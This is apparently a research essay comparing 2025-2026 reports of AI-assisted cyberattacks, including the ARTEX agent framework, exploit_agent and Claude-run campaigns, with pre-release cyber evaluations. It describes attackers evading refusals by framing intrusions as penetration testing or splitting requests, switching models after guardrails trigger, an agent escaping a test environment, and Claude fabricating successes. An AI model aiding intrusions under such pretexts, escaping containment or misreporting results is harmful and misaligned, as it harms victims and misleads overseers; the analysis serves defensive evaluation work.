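Conditions have changed since the summer's zero. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would be true if the classifiers had only stopped blocking harmless requests. It has also expanded the verification programme for organisations seeking access to Mythos, and business customers outside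 the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities. With more people using the models and fewer requests blocked, another zero over a full nine months would be stronger evidence than the summer's, provided Anthropic's detection had not worsened.

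## What Google, OpenAI and the FBI reported

Anthropic cannot see from its logs what attackers do with other companies' models, or with models they run on their own hardware. Google can see some of this because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. Its researchers can therefore study intrusions in which nobody used Gemini, Google's own family of models.

Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes its findings in a quarterly series, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In February 2026, the group described attackers becoming more productive at reconnaissance, malware development and social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack). In September and November, it described agents that carried out whole stages of an intrusion.

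### Gemini accounts and incident response

According to CyberInsider, the September edition of the series draws on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of hacking groups, and activity that Google's platform defences detected. Misuse of a Gemini account is evidence about Gemini and its safeguards, but an intrusion that Mandiant investigated may involve any company's model, or several.

The clearest case reported in September came from Mandiant. In the second quarter of 2026, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built an agent framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the framework compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, and that it fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. SecurityBrief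 Asia says the six hours included planning and building the operation. This makes the time more informative than the number of credentials, because an ordinary script can also steal passwords quickly once somebody has written it.

Mandiant also saw attackers break into cloud accounts to use the owners' AI services, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. Anthropic had described the same kind of theft from the developer's side, where the attacker looks like a paying customer.

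A responder may have to infer whether an attacker used AI. In May 2026, Google announced what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI, a script for bypassing two-factor login on a popular administration tool. The Hacker News' *Hackers Used AI to Develop First Known Zero-Day 2FA Bypass* (2026) explains that Google inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook style, many explanatory notes and invented severity score. Google had high confidence that a model had helped, but no evidence that it was Gemini.

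The main cases therefore say little about Gemini itself:

| Case | How Google learned of it | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day script, May | Analysis of the exploit | Unknown, with no sign of Gemini |
| PromptSpy, Android malware that asks a model what to do next on the phone's screen, May | Analysis of the malware | Gemini |
| Six-hour credential theft, September | Mandiant's investigation | An AI coding chatbot |
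| exploit_agent, November | A server the attacker left exposed | Several frontier and local models |

SecurityBrief US reports that Google disabled accounts and other assets tied to several of the September campaigns, and used what it observed to improve its model safety systems and internal security.

### The exploit_agent server

Google found exploit_agent on a staging server, where an attacker keeps tools and files for an operation. The software compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch to look for the flaw that the patch fixed, then drafted an exploit and ran it. It targeted organisations that had not yet installed the patch, so it did not need to find a previously unknown flaw.

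Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop". The claim covers one stage of the attack. A person had set up the framework and supplied the API keys for its models. A note in the configuration file described the system as a "pilot", so the operator may have been testing it.

The server held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, installing web shells and removing rival attackers' web shells. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not say how many organisations the operator attacked, or establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent led to any of the thefts. The operator could have stolen the data by hand.

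The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the configuration file were in Russian, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* rightly treats this as unreliable evidence of the operator's origin.

Other researchers had already seen an agent attempt something similar. In August, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described a Chinese hacker who sent instructions over Telegram to an agent running mainly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that the agent searched for exposed systems, downloaded public exploits and launched them without further input. In one session, it found 84 servers running a program with a known flaw and judged that one might be vulnerable, but it failed to break in because the server lacked the setting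 the attack required.

None of that hacker's autonomous attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked. exploit_agent goes further in one respect by writing its own exploits from patches. Unit 42 could tell which of the hacker's attacks had succeeded, but Google has not published enough for readers to tell which of exploit_agent's did.

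Google's forecast is more cautious than its statement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in the next three to six months, so Google evidently does not count exploit_agent as one.

Other signs of faster exploitation are harder to attribute to AI. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, but the count doesn't show how many of them attackers found with a model. Models also produce many exploits that don't work. After two PHP flaws were patched on 21 October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, and defenders had to check them all.

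### Open-source frameworks and their noise

GTG-1002's operators had to build their own framework in 2025, but a year later attackers could download one. Google names ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI, all open-source tools for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. According to TechRadar's *Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes*, one attacker used a customised version of PentAGI to probe many Asian organisations from August to early October 2026.

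These frameworks find and exploit fairly simple vulnerabilities, write single-use code, and change tactics depending on how the target responds. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity". It also says the mechanics of the intrusions are unchanged, and that attackers still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems.

An agent that tries hundreds of approaches in a few minutes leaves many more traces than a careful person who tries two. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that such tools interact with almost everything they encounter, which makes them likely to trip decoys. But these signs help only if someone reacts in time. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) cites Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems, who points out that defenders may get a warning within seconds but need an hour to decide whether to shut down a system the business relies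 on.

Victims do not always notice the noise, either. WorkOS, which provides tools for software developers, was slow to detect an ARTEX agent that broke into one of its internal sales applications. The agent had escaped from the test environment of a security researcher who was using ARTEX for cyber benchmark tests. An accident like this could look much like an attack to a victim that has only its logs to go on.

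Because these frameworks are noisy, responders probably find a larger share of the attacks that use them than of quiet attacks by skilled people. The recent surge in cases may therefore exaggerate how much hacking now involves agents. Google expects the tools to become stealthier, so responders could find fewer cases even if the number of attacks doesn't fall.

### ARTEX and the FBI alert

ARTEX went from release to widespread abuse the fastest. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it by August.

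The operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* describes how a model then breaks the goal into objectives that the system can verify. "Planner" agents decide the next steps, "worker" agents carry them out, and another agent reports the results to the operator with instructions for reproducing them.

On 7 October, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that a probable criminal had used ARTEX to breach a South Korean finance company. ARTEX's developer denied any involvement and withdrew the code the next day. By then, other people had made more than 12,000 forks, or copies they could keep and modify, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The withdrawal therefore did little to limit access.

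The FBI said in its 13 November alert that attackers had used ARTEX against organisations in government, finance, defence, healthcare and several other sectors, and that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công* attributes this figure to Microsoft, so the two organisations' claims about speed are not independent.

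The alert also cited the theft of some 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions, and an attack through ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says the ConnectWise attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* says the attackers tried to sign in to that many. The second account fits better with iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, which reports that the security firm Huntress had identified at least 162 compromised environments.

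CrowdStrike reported a similar gap between targets and victims for VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked espionage group. The group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine of them. A human steered the agents at key decision points, much as GTG-1002's operators had.

The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The design makes this plausible, but most of the users investigators have identified are poor examples of novices. On 25 November, Microsoft named six groups that had adopted ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group behind major intrusions at US telecommunications companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no new attack techniques in the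 tool. South Korean police have arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. That case could be better evidence that ARTEX helps novices if investigators publish what the suspects could do without it.

### Which models attackers connect to ARTEX

ARTEX relies on outside models and can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Grok, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The FBI says Chinese models are the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers have examined, with DeepSeek's Flash family leading by a wide margin. It attributes this to their capability, low cost and lack of observable guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

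Check Point, another security firm, found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had accidentally exposed their full databases, including the models in use and the instructions to the agents. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that three of the ten had American models configured. Researchers saw guardrails triggered only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

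In that case Anthropic's safeguards apparently worked, but the campaign continued. Anthropic's logs might show a few blocked requests and then nothing, just as they would if the attacker had given up.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* says CrowdStrike found that attackers still used Claude alongside ARTEX in the South Korean campaign, which ran from late September to early October. Anthropic's September report covered cases only up to August, so it could not have included this campaign.

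The Check Point databases also record a failed cryptocurrency campaign, in which agents exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives without further prompting from the operator. The agents found serious vulnerabilities but earned the attacker nothing. They sometimes mistook a successful server response for a successful theft. Claude's false reports had caused similar trouble for GTG-1002, but an operator reviewed them in that case.

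Nobody knows how many attackers use ARTEX. Check Point found 1,608 live control panels on the public internet, and Censys, a firm that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines exposing one. About 650 of the machines Censys found were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, so they may belong to very few operators. Some of the others probably belong to legitimate testers. Neither count includes attackers who put their panels behind a firewall.

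### The suspected breaches of US agencies

On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had probably used ARTEX to break into US government systems. This attribution comes from unnamed US officials. Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool* says the officials were "more confident" than before that China-affiliated hackers were responsible.

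The report concerned the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a system at the Agriculture Department, and an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, an official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach involved no classified information and that the agency had resolved it.

By that evening, none of the three agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible, and China's embassy denied the accusation. The newspaper said it was unclear how serious the breaches were or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing of earlier campaigns.

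Official statements support only part of this account. On 30 November, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agent frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It named no victims and blamed no country. The FBI's alert did not connect ARTEX to the agency breaches either. Microsoft has shown that Chinese state groups use the tool, but this does not establish that one of them carried out these intrusions. The code is freely available, so finding ARTEX on a victim's network is weak evidence of who was using it.

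### OpenAI's misuse reports

OpenAI's reports cover quite different activity. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in October 2025, describes three cyber cases. Russian-speaking criminals worked on malware and tools for stealing credentials. Korean-language users developed malware and software for controlling infected machines. A Chinese-speaking group wrote phishing emails and debugged its tools.

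In these cases ChatGPT helped prepare attacks, but OpenAI does not report that the model ran one inside a victim's network. For example, after the model refused openly malicious requests, the Russian speakers asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI said it could not independently verify what they did off its platform.

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these attackers "novel offensive capabilities", meaning ones they could not have got from public sources. That definition leaves out most of what Google and the FBI describe, because it does not cover an agent that uses familiar techniques against 200 organisations in 11 days.

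The finding also predates a September 2026 post on OpenAI's *Security* page about "critical capabilities" in the company's Astra model, so it cannot establish what attackers could do with newer models.

OpenAI's 2026 reports have mostly been about deception. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), the February report covered influence operations, a romance scam and fake law firms. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned to have it polish status reports on the same campaign.

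OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two more influence campaigns and no intrusions. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, describes a Russian operation built around a fake think tank. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from late September, is about people extracting its models' hidden reasoning, which could help them copy the models. OpenAI's October cases were also influence operations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. None of these later reports contains a new conclusion about what OpenAI's models add to hacking.

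Attackers had not necessarily stopped using OpenAI's models for intrusions. Microsoft thanked OpenAI for helping to investigate the Russian hotel Wi-Fi campaign in July 2026, so OpenAI evidently contributed to at least one intrusion investigation. It may have given investigators details of other cases without publishing them. Attackers may also have preferred models with weaker safeguards, as the ARTEX evidence suggests. The published reports are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

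### What each observer can see

Much of the disagreement between these accounts comes from where each observer stands.

| Observer | What it sees | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, answers and account details | The victim's network, and work done on other models |
| Incident responder | Traces on the victim's systems | Which model the attacker used, and attacks on everyone else |
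| Researcher who finds an attacker's exposed server | The attacker's tools, instructions and choice of models | Attackers who secure their servers |
| Operator of decoys | Whatever agents send to the decoy | Agents that never come across it |

Combining an AI company's records with outside researchers' findings can fill some of the gaps. In OpenAI's Chinese-language case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI knew what the account had asked for, and outside researchers knew about the phishing. The address connected the preparation to the attack, a link that neither side could have made alone.

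Amazon set up decoys that imitated the services through which software sends requests to AI models. According to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, agents running ARTEX sent the decoys requests that contained records of the agents' own campaigns. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the largest of these campaigns stole credentials for AI models and used them to search for more. Decoys of this kind are well suited to catching agents that look for stolen AI access, but they would miss an attacker who runs a model on their own hardware.

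A model on the attacker's own machines is the hardest case, because no outsider has the prompts and the victim sees only the resulting network traffic. OpenAI noted in June that China's covert influence work favours Chinese models that operators run locally, and exploit_agent used local models as well. (A Chinese model is not necessarily a local one, however. If an attacker reaches DeepSeek through an online service, whoever runs that service could keep the logs.)

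Investigators have learned the most about such operations from attackers' mistakes. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, Check Point read ten exposed databases, and Unit 42 could read a hacker's files because the hacker's AI agent had misconfigured a file server. These sources probably over-represent careless operators, and they also supply much of the evidence that autonomous attacks still fail. Incident responders' cases over-represent successful attacks, because organisations seldom call responders about failed ones. The true success rate could therefore be well above the rate seen on exposed servers and well below the rate in responders' cases.

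## What the field evidence shows that pre-release tests missed

Whether any of these intrusions contradicts a pre-release test depends on what the testers measured and concluded. For GTG-1002 and the extortion case before it, the relevant tests are those of the Claude models available in the summer of 2025, which were Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (released in May) and Opus 4.1 (released in August). Anthropic published the results in system cards, which are a developer's reports on a new model's abilities and risks.

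### The 2025 system cards

Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mainly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models worked in a standard hacking environment with tools such as Metasploit already installed. They had 30 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as a solution.

| Type of challenge | Number | Solved by Opus 4 | Solved by Sonnet 4 |
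|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Insecure software on a remote server | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reverse engineering | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Networks of several machines | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **58** | **31** | **25** |

The totals are sums of Anthropic's categories. *From Scripts to Strategy*, by Irregular, the security firm that worked on the tests with Anthropic, gives the same numbers solved but out of 48 challenges, so the percentages are uncertain. The drop in success with difficulty is clearer. Opus 4 solved 23 of the 29 easy challenges, which would each take an expert up to about an hour and a half, but only 5 of the 15 medium ones and 3 of the 14 hard ones.

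Anthropic's most realistic test used three cyber ranges of 25 to 50 machines each. Opus 4 attacked them through Incalmo, an agent framework for network attacks, and generally did better than the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic did not run Sonnet 4 on the ranges. It concluded that neither Opus 4 nor Sonnet 4 showed "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain", although a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance for the first time.

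Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for cyber, which the company believed needed ongoing assessment instead. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives this as the reason Anthropic ran only some of the cyber tests on Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges from the public Cybench set, compared with 16 for Opus 4. Anthropic considered the improvement incremental and did not ask its government partners to test the model again.

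Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, about two weeks after Anthropic detected GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers more tests, but the policy still had no cyber threshold. The model solved more than 80 percent of the 37 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, with 30 attempts at each. In a harder set of 23 private challenges, it scored close to zero on the most difficult ones.

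Anthropic also tested Claude models on nine ranges, this time without Incalmo. At least one model obtained something valuable from the network on only four of them. Anthropic took this as a sign of "a critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's ability to run mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish, and expert testers reached a similar view. Anthropic judged the model very unlikely to enable catastrophic cyber operations. It did not mention GTG-1002 in the card's chapter on cyber capabilities, although it had already begun to investigate the group.

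### The Last Ones

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test phishing or any other way of getting in. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

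AISI reported the April results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the May results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*. The July results come from AISI's joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) gives the average number of steps, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the number of completed attacks.

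| Model | Published | Average steps (of 32) | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

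Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. AISI first reported GPT-5.5's score as 2 in 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But the difference between Opus 4.6, which never finished, and the best models a few months later is too large to be luck.

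AISI acknowledges that the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that it does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response, which its ranges still lacked in July.

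The token budget has the opposite effect. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might get further. The range is easier than a real attack in some respects and more restrictive in others, and no published result shows which matters more.

### An ability that the tests underrated

The Incalmo ranges are the test closest to what Claude did for GTG-1002, which included mapping networks, exploiting flaws and trying stolen credentials on other systems. If the group used one of the summer's models, Sonnet 4.5 could probably have done the same work, because it matched or beat Opus 4.1 on almost every test. In that case, Anthropic's later verdict on Sonnet 4.5 looks too reassuring, and the "critical gap" would have applied only to a model working alone.

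GTG-1002 used Claude with a framework and had operators check its results. Anthropic had removed the Incalmo framework from its Sonnet 4.5 tests because the models had become more capable. In a later post, Anthropic reported that the model still could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine ranges without Incalmo. Removing the framework is a good way to find out what a model can do unaided, but a serious attacker will use one.

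Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. AISI estimates that Sonnet 4.5, on a small token budget, would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Suppose an attack consists of ten such tasks, and the model must complete all of them:

- With one attempt at each task, the chance of finishing is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.
- With up to three attempts at each, it is (1 − 0.2^3)^10, or about 92 percent.

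The second figure assumes that someone notices every failure, that a failure does no lasting damage and that each new attempt has the same chance of working. Recovering from failure is harder in real attacks, but a model that usually fails to finish a cyber range could still carry out most of a campaign if an operator or framework catches its mistakes.

Anthropic knew that its tests could understate what its models can do. It warned in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that bigger token budgets, better frameworks and repeated trials might together reveal much more ability. In a separate post about the model, Anthropic said that repeating a test many times gives a better picture of how a motivated attacker behaves, and that even models several generations older produced impressive results this way.

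The pre-release test scores also gave reason for concern. GTG-1002 relied on familiar techniques, and Opus 4 had solved all 11 of the easy website challenges. Anthropic had written that moderate success on such challenges could provide meaningful uplift. But it was looking for catastrophic risk, so it gave more weight to what the models could not do.

This is the best explanation of the mismatch, but the evidence cannot confirm it. Without knowing the model version and the number of attempts, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude did better in the field than in the tests, or did equally well but had more help.

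### Work that the published ranges did not cover

The published ranges did not include some of the tasks that attackers delegated to models. The clearest case is GTG-20006, which used agents to rebuild its malware until security products no longer detected it. A range without defences cannot test this, because it contains nothing that could detect the malware.

| What attackers did | Nearest published test | What the test leaves out |
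|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt malware after detection (GTG-20006) | Incalmo ranges and The Last Ones | Active defences |
| Attacked several organisations at once (GTG-1002) | The same ranges | More than one victim in each attempt |
| Resumed work from notes after a break (GTG-10007) | CyberGym, where the model reproduces known software flaws and can continue from summaries of its earlier work | Breaks between sessions, and a target that changes meanwhile |
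| Sorted stolen data by its value (GTG-1002) | Forensics challenges, where the model analyses logs and files to reconstruct events | Deciding what a spy or extortionist would want |

Some of these omissions are more serious than others. Attacking 30 organisations at once mostly requires running more copies of the software, so a result on one network helps predict results on the others. Sorting documents is ordinary office work, so people should have expected Claude to be able to do it. Resuming work after days away is harder to predict from a short test, because an error in the notes could carry over into every later session.

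The most important ability that pre-release tests missed is adapting to a defender. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes Opus 4 changing its approach when one failed, where earlier models had persisted. But responding to an active defender is harder than getting past a fixed obstacle, because the model has to infer what the defender noticed and may never learn it directly.

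Newer tests cover more of this. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes defences on the machines under attack. Agents could alter their malicious code to get past these defences, but they left warning signals and their results varied widely between runs. By June 2026, testers had measured something close to GTG-20006's method, though the group may already have been using it.

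AISI has also had several models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems, with the same detection systems in place. Every model found something worth fixing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a suite of 226 challenges built on real systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Tests built on real systems are more convincing, but they still need a defender who responds.

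Developers keep many of their challenges private, so it is hard to be certain that anything was never tested. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* mentions challenges involving network components such as firewalls, and some of these may have covered parts of this work. The omissions are clearest in the ranges, the tests that most resemble an intrusion.

### Known abilities and weak safeguards

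Sometimes testers had measured a model's ability correctly, and attackers used it because they faced few barriers. For example, the FBI attributed ARTEX users' preference for Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, to capability, low cost and lack of guardrails.

In July 2026, shortly before the first known attacks with ARTEX, AISI published evidence on all three for a related model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reported that the model performed about as well on single-skill hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, but a full attempt cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

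An operator who can afford 70 attempts for the price of one may reasonably prefer the weaker model. AISI did not test the Flash family in that post, but its results were broadly consistent with that preference. Better capability tests would have added little here. A developer also cannot ban users who run a downloaded copy of a model, as AISI notes, so any safeguards missing at release are difficult to add later.

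The same explanation partly fits GTG-1002, whose operators got past Claude's training by presenting their work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic's separate tests for malicious uses of its coding tools are the closest match to this tactic. But the capability tests were also relevant, because Anthropic monitored them for refusals and found that refusals did not lower the scores. If the tested models had their normal safety training, this suggested that Claude would readily attack a system when the task looked like an exercise.

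The system cards suggest that the safeguards and the tests were both partly to blame for the GTG-1002 case. Anthropic foresaw some uplift but expected its models' lack of autonomy to limit the harm.

### Causes outside any single model

The hacktivist who attacked 42 European targets ran Claude on stolen API keys for a month. No test of Claude's hacking ability could have revealed this problem, because the model would perform the same on a stolen key as on a paid one. The nearest useful test would be for staff to misuse a customer's key, with the customer's agreement, and measure how long Anthropic's account monitoring took to detect it.

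Accurate tests of individual models can also miss what those models can do together. exploit_agent had access to several models, and one ARTEX operator switched to Chinese models after being blocked by Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose an attack needs a plan and an exploit. Model A produces a good plan 90 percent of the time but always refuses to write exploits. Model B produces a good plan only 30 percent of the time, but it never refuses and writes a working exploit 80 percent of the time. Alone, A never succeeds and B succeeds 24 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.8). An attacker who uses A for the plan and B for the exploit succeeds 72 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8).

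Anthropic came close to testing a combination of models in 2025. For one CyberGym result in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, it pooled 30 attempts by each of four Claude models and counted the tasks that at least one model had solved. But the models worked separately, so none could build on another's progress, and none came from a competitor with different safeguards.

The field evidence does not show that combining models helps as much as in the example. An operator may connect several models just to save money, or to have a spare when one account is banned. Testers would have to run the attacker's framework with each model alone and then with all of them together to tell these explanations apart.

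### Where the tests suggested more than attackers achieved

Pre-release tests may also overestimate how well models perform in real attacks. GTG-1002 had only a handful of confirmed intrusions, and Claude reported credentials that did not work. Someone who had looked only at the models' capture-the-flag scores might have expected better results.

One reason is that those scores reward a single success in many attempts. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a challenge each time, its chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 percent. An attacker on a live network may not get 30 attempts. If each failure carries some risk that defenders will notice and throw the attacker out, the chance of eventually succeeding is

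p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

where p is the chance that an attempt works and d is the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack. With p at 5 percent and d at 20 percent, the result is about 21 percent. The model is exactly as skilled as before, but the attack is now much more likely to fail than to succeed.

False reports of success are another reason. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the hidden text proves that the model succeeded, and false claims do no harm because the scoring software rejects them. An attacker has to try a claimed result to find out whether it is real, and the agents in the failed cryptocurrency campaign were sometimes wrong about whether they had succeeded.

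Anthropic had seen signs of this weakness in its own tests. In the reward hacking chapter of the Sonnet 4.5 card, it noted that the model could be overconfident and not self-critical enough when coding. But it had no evaluation that could reliably measure how common this was in real use. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing about GTG-1002, similarly argue that capability and reliability are advancing at different rates. A capability score can show what might work for an attacker, but the attacker has to do more checking when the model is less reliable.

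The low number of confirmed intrusions is weaker evidence than the model's fabricated results, because account bans may explain some of the failed attempts. The fabrications were the model's own errors, which Anthropic observed directly, and they appear to have slowed the attackers.

### The argument that the tests missed nothing

There is a good case that none of this reflects badly on the tests. A capability test measures what a model can do under stated conditions. It does not predict who will misuse the model, how many will try or when they will start. Anthropic's verdicts were also narrower than critics sometimes suggest. It said in 2025 that its models were unlikely to cause a cyber catastrophe, and neither GTG-1002 nor the extortion campaign was a catastrophe.

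The attackers also used familiar techniques. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the campaigns so far exploited unpatched systems, default credentials and exposed services, and that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. Testers had already found Claude fairly good at exploiting known kinds of flaw. On this view, GTG-1002 confirmed Claude's scores on the easy challenges and gave no reason to revise its poor scores on the hard ones.

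The rest of the gap between pre-release tests and field evidence could be due to the time it takes to build a framework like GTG-1002's. A test in May can be right about what a model can do even if nobody does it until September. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models' gains are in line with long-term trends. It cites a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software-engineering test would rise from roughly 60 to 87 percent within about a year. If progress is that predictable, the attacks should not have surprised anyone who read the test results.

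A correct measurement can look like a missed one afterwards if it didn't change any decisions. In the blog post *It was in the system card*, onyxdigital describes a different kind of incident, in which an agent under evaluation by AISI attacked a real open-source project. "Nothing was missed," onyxdigital writes. According to the post, AISI had accurately measured and published the relevant ability four days earlier, but nobody had connected the finding to a decision about how to contain the models. A personal blog is thin evidence for what happened at AISI.

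None of the field cases proves that a published score was wrong. The ARTEX attacks fit AISI's measurements well, and capability testers were never responsible for stolen keys. GTG-1002 is also poor evidence that Sonnet 4.5's tests failed, because Anthropic detected the campaign before it released the model.

But the argument is a better defence of the scores than of the conclusions Anthropic drew from them. Anthropic was also concerned about harms short of catastrophe. One scenario in the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 system card was a substantial increase in small attacks by unsophisticated criminals, and Anthropic wrote that the main barrier was the ability to automate or accelerate such attacks. About three months after releasing the models, it reported that one criminal using Claude Code had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month. This case does not establish that attacks increased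 overall, but it suggests that the barrier was lower than Anthropic thought, at least for someone willing to supervise the model.

If attackers can do serious damage with easy, familiar techniques, poor scores on expert challenges are less reassuring than they seem. Anthropic gave weight to near-zero scores at the highest difficulty and to the five ranges that no model could solve. But GTG-1002's operators seem to have had little need for the skills those tests measured, because they needed a model that could do routine work quickly and keep going for hours.

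Progress has also been less smooth than the Frontier Model Forum suggests. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The forum's example concerns general software engineering, which is related to hacking but broader.

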